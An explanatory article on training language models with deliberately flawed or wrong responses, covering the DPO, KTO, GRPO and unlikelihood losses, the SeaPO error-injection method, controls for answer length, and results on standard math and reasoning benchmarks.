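# Training language models on deliberately flawed responses

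## What a flawed response is and how a model can be trained on one

A flawed response is a wrong answer, or a stretch of wrong reasoning, used to train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models learn from examples. Some research groups deliberately train them on wrong answers, which they collect or create with a chosen type of error, even though the obvious policy is to use only good examples.

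These groups disagree about how to use a wrong answer. Some train the model to avoid it, others show it to the model with a correction, and a few train the model to copy it unchanged. Other researchers think wrong answers are harmful and should be discarded. Much of the disagreement comes from details of training, because the same wrong answer can have opposite effects under different methods.

### How training works

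Training starts with next-token prediction. A language model takes in some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is 1.39 for a token given a probability of 0.25, and 0.11 for one given 0.9. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the text is true. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked several sizes of the model GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, and the largest one answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. They call such answers imitative falsehoods, false statements that are likely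 given the text the model trained on.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to narrower data. Developers collect questions with responses they approve of, and the model learns to reproduce each response token by token. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models this way on about 7,500 school problems with written solutions. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its steps, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and 5.2% when it was trained to give only the answer. Supervised fine-tuning can only make the responses in its data more likely, including any wrong solutions among them.

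Preference training also makes some responses less likely. These responses are called negatives. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why this is useful with the example of a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should not write them. In the older form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty that keeps it close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model as it was at the start of this training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the reward model and train on the pairs of answers directly, a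 method now known as DPO.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check answers, so nobody needs to compare them. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers bases the reward on these checks. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, uses it as the last stage and gives a reward only when the checker confirms the answer. A well-known algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model produces a group of answers (64 in that work), and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a reward model. With a checker, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains.

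Suppose a group of four answers contains one right one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO therefore routinely trains on wrong answers, but they are errors the model makes unprompted when it answers normally, and nobody chose them. If all four answers are wrong, every score is zero and the group provides no training signal.

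*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes what each training method is usually used for. Supervised fine-tuning teaches format and basic instruction following, preference training mainly shapes style, and reinforcement learning improves performance on tasks whose answers can be checked. By this account, using preference training to reduce errors of fact and logic is somewhat outside its normal use.

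### Three types of error on one problem

One word problem can show the main types of flawed response. It comes from GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of school math problems, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) quotes it as a sample. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many does she sell in total?

| Version | Response |
|---|---|
| Correct | In May she sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips. Altogether she sold 48 + 24 = 72. |
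| Correctness error | In May she sold 48 / 2 = 26 clips. Altogether she sold 48 + 26 = 74. |
| Logic error | In May she sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips. May came after April, so the May figure replaces the April one. Altogether she sold 24. |
| Hallucination | In May she sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips. She sold another 10 at the school fair. Altogether she sold 48 + 24 + 10 = 82. |

The three types come from *SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a method that trains models to avoid them. A correctness error is a mistake of fact or calculation. A logic error is reasoning that contradicts itself, runs in a circle or reaches a conclusion its steps do not support, even if the facts are correct. A hallucination is invented material, like the school fair.

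The categories overlap. Rao and colleagues also list reasoning errors under correctness, and an invented school fair is a factual mistake too, so two careful people could sort the same answers differently. An automatic checker only compares each answer with the correct one, 72, so it gives 74, 24 and 82 the same score of zero.

A checker can also miss a flaw altogether if it looks only at the final answer. Suppose a model writes that half of 48 is 26, then adds 48 and 24 and gets 72, which is the correct answer despite the earlier error. Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions by their final answer alone, and acknowledged that some with flawed reasoning passed as correct.

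### Where the wrong answers come from

One way to produce a wrong answer is to add an error to a correct one, called an injected error. A person can do this, or a rule that changes a number in each solution, or a language model with suitable instructions. Rao and colleagues give the language model the question, the correct response, and the name and description of an error type, and tell it to output only the altered response. This method lets the developer choose the type of error and compare the flawed response with the correct one. However, the model being trained may never have made the injected error itself. For example, a current model is very unlikely to write that half of 48 is 26, so training it not to may change very little.

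Sampling avoids that problem. The developer has the model answer the same question many times and keeps the answers that the checker marks wrong. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions for each training problem. The errors are the model's own, but the developer doesn't choose their type, and they become rarer as the model improves. A model that solves the clips problem 95 times in 100 makes only about one error in every 20 answers. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) also criticize sorting by the final answer because it groups trivial formatting mistakes with deeply flawed reasoning.

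Di and colleagues instead train a separate model to produce near-miss negatives, which are wrong but hard to tell from correct responses. They use GRPO with the reward reversed, so that a well-formed response earns more for a wrong answer than for a right one, and more still if its reasoning looks sound. A response in a broken format earns a penalty, because otherwise the model could earn its reward by garbling the answer until the checker could not read it. This method requires a good deal of extra machinery, including a reward model to judge how sound the reasoning looks. The errors also come from the separate model rather than from the model being trained on them. Di and colleagues built one such error-producing model and used its output to train three others, two of which differ from it in size or family.

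### Five uses for one wrong answer

If a flawed response gives the answer 74 and the correct answer is 72, a developer can pair the two responses and run DPO with the flawed one as the rejected response. This should make the correct response more likely and the flawed one less likely.

It is also possible to train a second model on the wrong answer and subtract the result. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on 74 and thousands of answers like it, until the copy is reliably bad at arithmetic. The copy's parameters now differ from the original's, and the difference is a rough record of what changed. In the simplest version the developer takes some multiple of it away from the original:

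$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{wrong}} - \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original parameters, $\theta_{\text{wrong}}$ for the copy's, and $\alpha$ for how much to subtract. The problem is that the subtraction also includes other things the copy learned, such as how to lay out a solution about clips.

Correction keeps the wrong answer in the training text and follows it with a fix. The text might contain the line with 26, then a remark that half of 48 is 24, then the sum done again to reach 72. Labelling takes less work. The developer puts a "wrong" or "right" tag before each response, fine-tunes the model on both kinds, and supplies the "right" tag when the model is in use. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) included a method of this kind in a comparison on general chat data. The method never did better than DPO, and it did clearly worse among models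 of 13 billion parameters or more.

Imitating the answer means fine-tuning on it with no tag or correction, so the model learns to write 74. Most of the response is still sound. It follows the right plan, halving the April figure and adding the two months, and only a number is wrong. Wrong responses used this way are called incorrect traces. Di and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such training improved out-of-domain results, meaning results on kinds of task that were not in the training data.

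Or the developer can discard wrong answers like 74, using the checker to keep only the responses that answer 72. The model then can't learn anything from the discarded answers, and any wrong answers the checker misses stay in the training data.

### The DPO and KTO losses

Rejection has the most mathematics behind it, and two losses do most of the work. The first is the one Rafailov and colleagues derived for DPO:

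$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\,r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\,\big]\Big)\Big]$$

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The question is $x$, the preferred response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to question $x$ under the model in training, which has parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the frozen reference model. The log-ratio $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. It is therefore the logarithm of the factor by which the response has become more or less likely since training began. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into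 one between 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the reference model, because with a larger $\beta$ a smaller change in the log-ratios is enough to lower the loss.

At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after some training with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio of the answer 72 has risen to +0.5, which makes that response 1.65 times as likely as before, and the log-ratio of the answer 74 has fallen to −1.5, which makes it 0.22 times as likely as before. The margin is 0.1 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.2. Since $\sigma(0.2)$ is 0.550, the loss is now 0.598.

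Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update's weight is smaller the better the model already separates the two. For this pair, the weight was 0.5 at the start and is 0.45 now. It is above 0.5 for a pair in which the model ranks the rejected response higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

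The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the log-ratios had been −1 and −3, the loss would still be 0.598, even though the correct response would be only a little over a third as likely as before training. A falling DPO loss therefore does not prove that the model gives the correct answer more often.

The other consequence is that when an injected error leaves the opening of a response unchanged, the training signal comes entirely from the error and the tokens after it. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Both responses about Natalia are identical up to the equals sign, so the terms for those tokens cancel, and the comparison starts at the 24 in one and the 26 in the other. Two independently sampled answers, by contrast, may differ from the first word for reasons unrelated to arithmetic.

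Ethayarajh and colleagues designed their loss for data without pairs. KTO is short for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point. Each response needs only a label, desirable or undesirable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right]$$

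$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The symbols $x$, $y$, $\mathcal{D}$, $\mathbb{E}$ and $\sigma$ mean the same as before, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio from DPO. The value of a response, $v$, goes up when a desirable response becomes more likely or an undesirable one less likely. The number $\beta$, usually 0.1, controls how quickly that value levels off. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, both 1 by default, set how much desirable and undesirable responses count, and $\lambda_y$ is the one that applies to $y$.

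The reference point $z_0$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the reference model, which measures how far the model's responses in general have drifted. Computing it exactly would take too much sampling, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing questions with responses to other questions in the same batch, and they replace negative estimates with zero. They treat $z_0$ as a constant when computing gradients.

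The flawed answer 74 has a log-ratio of −1.5. With $z_0$ at zero and the default settings, its value is $\sigma(0.15)$, or 0.537, and its loss is 0.463, down from 0.5 at the start. The answer 72 is a separate example with a loss of 0.488, and the data doesn't have to include it.

That freedom suits manufactured errors, which are easy to make in bulk. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise setting the weights so that the total weight of desirable responses is 1 to 1.5 times that of undesirable ones. If there are three flawed answers for every correct one and $\lambda_U$ is 1, $\lambda_D$ should be between 3 and 4.5.

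KTO also gives almost no weight to a response that lies very far from the reference point in either direction. If a correct answer is mislabeled "undesirable" but the model has become much more likely to give it, the example gets very little weight in KTO, whereas DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. For the same reason, KTO can give too little weight to a difficult error that the model needed to learn about.

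Ethayarajh and colleagues found in one test that switching from DPO to KTO on the same data raised a model's GSM8K score from 40.0% to 53.5%. They used ordinary rated chat responses, not deliberately flawed ones, and concluded that no single loss is best in every setting.

### The standard tests

Six benchmarks recur in the results, and they are old by the field's standards. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best models had already passed 90% on BBH.

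- GSM8K tests multi-step arithmetic on school word problems that take two to eight steps.
- MATH, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, tests harder problem solving on 12,500 problems from high-school competitions.
- BBH, or BIG-Bench Hard, tests varied reasoning on 23 tasks where, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), no model at the time beat the average human rater.
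- HumanEval, by Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tests programming on 164 hand-written Python problems, and a score called pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes its unit tests.
- MMLU, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, tests knowledge and problem solving with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
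- TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, on 817 questions that some people answer falsely, and its multiple-choice version goes by the probabilities the model gives to true and false answers.

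## Training against errors of chosen types

In ordinary preference data, the rejected answer may not be worse than the preferred one. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, has about 64,000 questions with four answers each, written by several language models and scored by GPT-4. A common recipe uses the best-scored answer as the preferred one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one. If all four answers are good, training makes a good answer less likely. If GPT-4 made a scoring mistake, the rejected answer may be the better of the two.

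Rao and colleagues designed SeaPO to avoid this problem by injecting errors. When a developer adds an error to a good answer, there is much less doubt about which version is worse. The developer also knows the type of error and can target a known weakness. For example, a model that invents facts can be trained against many answers that contain invented facts. The method needs no scoring model, and adding an error to an answer is easier than judging which of two decent answers is better. If the two versions are otherwise alike, the error is the main difference the model can learn from.

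Injecting an error into the rejected answer doesn't make the preferred answer right, however. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, the "correct" answer to a question about Descartes' age describes the arrangement of atoms as the foundation of all knowledge, and the flawed version replaces the atoms with tiny invisible fairies. The flawed version is clearly worse, but the answer that training makes more likely is not good either.

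### From repeated words to swapped names

The idea of training against a chosen flaw is older than preference training on chatbots. In 2019 the flaw was repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, measured how often short word sequences recurred in the text a model wrote when it always chose the likeliest next token. The figure was 43%, against 0.5% in human text. Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to the usual loss at each position $t$:

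$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha\sum_{c\,\in\,\mathcal{C}_t}\log\big(1-p_\theta(c\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the correct token $x_t$, given the tokens before it, $x_{<t}$. The set $\mathcal{C}_t$ contains the tokens to discourage, and $\alpha$ weights the penalty. When $\alpha$ is 1, a discouraged token with probability 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds 0.11. Welleck and colleagues discouraged words that had already appeared in the text, except the correct next word.

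The penalty in unlikelihood training almost vanishes once a token is unlikely. Under DPO, however, cutting a rejected response's probability from one in a million to one in a billion counts as much as cutting it from one in ten to one in ten thousand. Many injected errors are things the model would hardly ever write, so unlikelihood training would have little effect on them, while DPO can keep making them less likely.

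Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended the method to other flaws, including contradiction. They used pairs of dialogue sentences already labeled for whether one contradicted the other. They trained the model normally on the consistent pairs. For the contradictory pairs, they applied the penalty to every token of the contradicting sentence, including the harmless ones.

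Summarization researchers then began to generate errors by rule. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) addressed the lack of labelled data for training a program to check summaries against their sources. It took sentences from the source and corrupted them by negating them or by swapping a name, number or pronoun. In one example, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". The paper used these errors to train the checker, not the model that wrote the summaries. *GO FIGURE* (2020) used similar typed errors to test automatic measures of factual accuracy. It separated intrinsic errors, which misuse a name from the source document, from extrinsic errors, which bring in a name from elsewhere.

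All these methods assume that corrupting a good summary produces a useful example of a bad one, as *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) spelled out. That might not hold if real models make different mistakes, so in *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) looked at real mistakes first. Two annotators marked the errors in 600 summaries by BART and PEGASUS, two leading models of the time. Extrinsic errors were the most common, and 58.7% of BART's summaries had at least one. More than 55% of the intrinsic errors involved names, so one of the corruption methods swaps names. For example, it changes where a starving owl was found from Flintshire to Bettisfield, another place in the article.

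Cao and Wang trained the summarizing models themselves on these corrupted summaries, along with some of the models' own low-confidence output. They used a contrastive loss, which makes the model's internal representations of correct summaries more similar to each other and less similar to those of flawed ones. This produced more factual summaries than unlikelihood training on the same flawed examples.

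They also ran into two problems that recur in later work. When a language model filled in blanked-out names without seeing the article, the result could drift off topic, which made the flawed summary too easy to spot. The annotators often disagreed about which words were errors of which type. Their agreement was 0.35 on one dataset and 0.45 on the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

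### How SeaPO makes and uses its errors

SeaPO applies the same idea to general chat models, but uses three types of error (correctness, logic and hallucination) instead of swapped names. The model being trained inserts these errors into the preferred UltraFeedback answers itself. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o write the prompt for this step.

In one example from Rao and colleagues, the question is why people need to drink water every day. The correct answer is that water helps the body work properly, for example by regulating temperature and removing waste. The answer with a correctness error is that people only need to drink water once a week. The answer with a logic error is that water is wet, so drinking it makes your body wetter. The answer with a hallucination is that water contains tiny robots that fix your bones.

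In the main version of SeaPO, the three types make up equal shares of the flawed answers. The model trains on these and the original preferred answers, using KTO with the usual $\beta$ of 0.1. To save memory, the training adjusts only a small set of added parameters. It runs for 5,731 updates of 64 responses each.

The water examples are complete rewrites, so the two versions differ in more than the error. The errors are also crude, and a current chatbot is very unlikely to claim that water contains robots.

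Rao and colleagues checked the injection by having two large models judge whether each answer contained a given type of error. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, found logic errors in 11,249 of the original answers and 45,815 of the altered ones, and hallucinations in 6,515 and 47,069. This supports the complaint about ordinary rejected answers, since most of them apparently had no error of a given type. But if the check covered all 64,000 or so questions, the judges found the requested error in only about 60% to 75% of the altered answers, which weakens the guarantee that an altered answer contains the chosen error.

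They also asked judges to ignore factual errors and score 1,000 answers for structure, fluency, relevance, depth and consistency. One judge gave the original rejected answers an average of 6.87 out of 10, and the versions with injected errors averages between 6.65 and 6.91. The injected errors therefore did not make the writing much worse, as the method requires.

The error types also overlap in the training data. One example is a true-or-false question about whether exams are the best way to measure a person's knowledge. The correct answer begins "False" and lists other ways. In the version with a correctness error, "False" is followed by the claim that exams are the only way. This answer also contradicts itself, which is a logic error by SeaPO's definition.

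Unlike Cao and Wang, Rao and colleagues did not first measure which errors their models make. They assume a developer has already done that analysis, and they acknowledge as a limitation that they did not do it for specific tasks.

### What SeaPO changed

Rao and colleagues tested four models on the six standard benchmarks. TruthfulQA contributes two scores, MC1 and MC2. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the true option the highest probability, and MC2 is the total share of probability it gives to true answers. The table gives scores for two of the models before training, after KTO on ordinary UltraFeedback answers, and after SeaPO. The last row averages these published scores without TruthfulQA.

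| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary rejected answers | Qwen2.5-7B, SeaPO | Llama3-8B, before | Llama3-8B, ordinary rejected answers | Llama3-8B, SeaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.2 | 46.8 | 56.5 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 25.8 |
| GSM8K | 72.5 | 73.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 75.3 | 72.2 |
| BBH | 67.5 | 59.4 | 67.0 | 68.5 | 67.6 | 62.9 |
| HumanEval | 88.7 | 90.9 | 88.6 | 75.5 | 77.5 | 79.5 |
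| MMLU | 72.8 | 72.9 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 42.4 | 51.0 | 60.2 | 36.2 | 38.9 | 55.0 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | 59.3 | 65.3 | 70.9 | 51.8 | 56.3 | 66.1 |
| Average | 64.3 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 57.3 | 58.4 | 60.9 |
| Average without TruthfulQA | 69.7 | 68.7 | 72.0 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 61.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B gained 9.3 points on MATH and 17.8 on MC1, while its HumanEval and MMLU scores stayed flat. Rao and colleagues say knowledge changed little because models acquire most of it in pretraining. They advise against reading much into HumanEval changes of two points or less, because the benchmark has so few problems.

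The method made Llama3-8B much more truthful as measured by TruthfulQA, but the model lost 2.2 points on MATH, 2.9 on GSM8K and 5.6 on BBH. Its overall average still rose, from 57.3 to 60.9, because two of the seven scores come from TruthfulQA. Without them, the average fell from 62.6 to 61.0, and ordinary UltraFeedback training did better. Rao and colleagues write that models with 8 billion parameters or more improve in reasoning. That is true of Qwen2.5-14B, whose BBH score rose from 73.7 to 78.9, but not of Llama3-8B.

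For Qwen2.5-7B, the same calculation reduces the gain from 5.8 points to 2.3, so TruthfulQA accounts for about 72% of the total improvement. The remaining gain comes almost entirely from the two mathematics tests. With TruthfulQA left out, SeaPO still beat ordinary rejected answers on all three Qwen models, by 2.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 7 billion and 2.5 at 14 billion. This is decent evidence that rejected answers with deliberate errors can work better than answers a scoring model ranked lower, at least within one model family.

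### Does the type of error matter?

SeaPO's more specific claim is that the type of error matters, and that training against the errors common in a task improves performance on that task. To test this, Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on each type of error alone, on mixtures, and on untargeted errors. They produced the untargeted errors by telling the model to spoil the answer but not which type of error to use. In another version, every flawed answer contained all three types. The last column is again recalculated without TruthfulQA.

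| Injected errors | MATH | GSM8K | MC1 | Average | Average without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 47.2 | 72.5 | 42.4 | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| Untargeted | 56.6 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 | 71.3 |
| Logic | 54.5 | 71.8 | 59.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Correctness | 54.7 | 69.6 | 57.8 | 68.3 | 70.4 |
| Hallucination | 53.7 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 69.9 | 71.3 |
| Logic and correctness | 52.9 | 79.8 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
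| Logic and hallucination | 52.5 | 77.5 | 62.8 | 70.7 | 71.9 |
| Correctness and hallucination | 53.9 | 75.7 | 61.8 | 70.2 | 71.6 |
| All three, in separate answers | 56.5 | 75.4 | 60.2 | 70.2 | 72.0 |
| All three, in each answer | 55.8 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 69.1 | 73.7 |

Most of the improvement doesn't depend on targeting specific error types. Untargeted errors raised the average from 64.3 to 68.5, about 70% of the gain from the full mixture, which reached 70.2. Untargeted errors also gave the highest MATH score in the table.

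Training against a type of error also did not reliably help on tasks where that error is common. Rao and colleagues list mathematical calculation as a task where correctness errors are common, yet training against correctness errors alone lowered the GSM8K score from 72.5 to 69.6. Training against hallucinations raised it to 74.4. When TruthfulQA is excluded, training against any single type of error did no better than training against untargeted errors.

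The claim is better supported for truthfulness. The four highest MC1 scores in the table come from models trained on data with hallucinations, either alone or alongside other error types in separate answers. But the model trained on answers that each contained all three types, including hallucinations, had the lowest MC1 score of any trained model, 50.2. It also had the best average without TruthfulQA, 73.7. How the errors are combined may therefore matter as much as which types are used.

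Many of these differences are about a point, and Rao and colleagues report one random seed, with no estimate of how much the scores would change in a repeat run. The ranking of single error types is therefore unreliable, but the gains over the untrained model on MATH and TruthfulQA are large enough to take seriously.

Severity made a clearer difference than type. When prompts specified the severity of the errors but not their type, the average scores were 66.4 for minor errors, 67.4 for moderate, 68.5 for major and 64.4 for critical, where almost the whole answer is wrong. The scores for major errors are identical to the untargeted ones on every test, so they appear to be from the same run. Critical errors helped little, probably because the answers were bad in every way. A judge that ignored factual errors gave them 3.46 out of 10, against 6.51 for major errors, so the model could distinguish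 them from good answers by general quality without learning much about mistakes.

Minor errors came third of the four, which doesn't fit a simple rule that subtler errors are better, possibly because some of the minor edits left the answers still acceptable. All four levels lowered the GSM8K score, to between 62.1 and 70.8. Rao and colleagues place RISE, a method that injects errors into mathematics solutions, at the major level, and argue from this that targeted errors beat random ones. However, they did not run RISE in this comparison.

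They also varied the size of the model that writes the errors. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 with errors from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 70.2 with its own errors, and 71.0 with errors from a 72-billion-parameter model. The gap between the first two averages comes entirely from TruthfulQA. On the remaining benchmarks, which cover mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge, errors from the smallest model and the model's own errors both gave an average of 72.0. Errors from the largest model gave 73.0, because of a GSM8K score of 83.5.

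The choice of data affected scores more than the choice of loss. On ordinary UltraFeedback answers, DPO averaged 64.8 and KTO 65.7. On SeaPO's answers, DPO averaged 69.4 and KTO 70.2.

### The length cue

A model can also learn to distinguish flawed answers from correct ones by something other than the error. Rao and colleagues observed that injecting hallucinations often went with noticeably shorter outputs. It isn't clear whether they mean the injector's flawed answers or the model's answers after training, but either would be a problem.

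Suppose the correct answers are about 60 tokens long and the hallucinated ones about 30. The model can then lower its loss by becoming less likely to stop after 30 tokens. This makes every short answer less likely, whether true or false, without teaching the model anything about facts. DPO and KTO both use the total log-probability of a response, so their losses don't distinguish this shortcut from a real improvement.

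If the trained model's own answers instead became shorter, training changed its style as well as its accuracy. Rao and colleagues note that short answers can hurt performance on complex reasoning because models do better when they write out their steps. That could explain Llama3-8B's losses on MATH, GSM8K and BBH, but they don't report the answer lengths needed to confirm it. TruthfulQA scores, which have other weaknesses too, depend on the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, so they could also shift if training changed the probabilities of short statements.

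Different errors affect length differently. In the problem about Natalia's clips, writing 26 for 24 leaves the length the same, the invented school fair adds a sentence, and the logic error replaces the final sum with something else. *GO FIGURE* suggested in 2020 that future work might control for length when injecting errors.

In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (September 2026) used DPO to train a model to compare two accounts of the same event. The model must list the statements on which the accounts agree, those on which they conflict, and those that appear in only one. The preferred response is the correct list. The rejected one usually comes from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and has one of three kinds of error. An omission leaves out a correct item, a false positive adds a wrong one, and a replacement swaps a correct item for a wrong one.

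Replacements keep the number of items about the same, so the model can't identify the rejected list by its length. For this reason Hossain and Karmaker made them the largest group, at 45% to 55% of the rejected responses depending on the type of list. They also limited how far the other errors from the small model could change a list. For a correct list of $|G|$ items, the difference can be at most

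$$\Delta_{\max}=\max\big(1,\ \text{round}(0.25\,|G|)\big)$$

A list of eight agreements can therefore gain or lose at most two items. When the small model produced no suitable error, they altered the correct list themselves, using wrong items from the same two accounts. For instance, they would spoil a list of conflicts by adding two statements that agree. This keeps the wrong item on topic and avoids the drift that Cao and Wang described.

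The control for length is only partial. Omissions and false positives each make up 25% of the rejected lists for agreements, so their effects on length roughly balance. For conflicts, the target was 15% omissions and 40% false positives, which makes the rejected lists longer on average. Lists of conflicts also have only about two items each, so one extra item is a large change.

DPO did badly on conflicts. Results are F1 scores, which combine the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. Qwen-3-8B scored 22.7 with the best prompt, 18.6 after DPO, and 50.8 after supervised fine-tuning on the correct lists. On agreements, DPO raised the score from 40.7 to 46.3 and fine-tuning raised it to 60.0.

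Hossain and Karmaker suggest that DPO had a weak signal because the two lists in a pair may differ in only a few items. If so, a developer who removes shortcuts more carefully also weakens the signal, because the two responses become more alike. But fine-tuning also used a learning rate 40 times higher than DPO did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. They compared training methods, not different mixes of errors, so their results don't show how much the length control helped.

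### Training a model to make the errors

Injected errors can also be ones that the model in training would be unlikely to make, and having a strong model write every error is expensive. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by training a small model to produce the errors.

Xu and colleagues wanted models that read images and text to handle unsafe requests better. Before it answers, the model writes a series of labelled checks, which they call virtual tools. It might describe the image in one check, assess the user's intent in another, and decide whether to refuse in a third. The tools are only text, and no outside program runs. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on good examples, continues with DPO and ends with GRPO.

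The rejected responses for the DPO stage have five types of error:

- The model skips a check that the request needs.
- It picks a check that doesn't suit the request.
- The content of a check doesn't match its label.
- A check includes invented or false information.
- One check doesn't follow logically from the one before.

Xu and colleagues first had Gemini 3.0 Pro, a large commercial model, rewrite good responses to produce 3,000 seed errors. Each rewrite contained one type of error, chosen at random with equal probability. They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on the seeds and used it to write flawed responses for the full set of 18,654 pairs. They wanted to improve Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself and its 7-billion-parameter version, so errors from the fine-tuned model should look more like those models' own text than Gemini's errors would.

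This approach gives up some of the control that made injected errors attractive. Gemini received the correct response and the type of error to add, but the small model receives only the user's request and writes a flawed response from scratch. The type of error is therefore unspecified, and the response need not share any text with the correct one. A response with a skipped check may also be shorter, which would make length a cue again.

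Adding DPO after fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score from 73.2 to 77.0, its helpfulness from 61.6 to 73.2, and the rigor of its reasoning from 66.8 to 77.9. Each score is the percentage of answers that GPT-5-mini gave top marks, averaged over five safety benchmarks. GRPO can achieve some of the same gain without DPO. The model scored 84.4 for safety and 76.1 for helpfulness with fine-tuning and GRPO alone, and 86.3 and 80.8 with all three stages.

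Xu and colleagues call the DPO stage essential, which is a strong claim for gains of about two and five points. Their main comparison adds and removes whole training stages, and every version with DPO uses the same kind of rejected response. It therefore can't show whether the five error types worked better than untargeted errors would have.

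## Training against errors that are nearly right

A model learns little from an error it would never make, such as the claim in SeaPO that water contains tiny robots. That claim already has almost no probability, so training against it frees almost none for better answers. DPO also soon gives such a pair little weight, because the model can identify the robot answer by its subject alone and the log-ratios of the good and bad answers quickly move far apart. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a gap of 30 between them cuts the weight from 0.5 to about 0.05.

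Some researchers therefore look for negative examples that differ from a correct answer only in the detail that makes them wrong. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trace this idea to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on "near-miss" examples. They found that plausible wrong answers to science questions taught a model more than unrelated text did.

The method RISE produces wrong solutions that are nearly right because they share almost every word with a correct one. Di and colleagues' method, PNS (plausible negative samples), is meant to produce wrong solutions that look convincing even if their wording is quite different.

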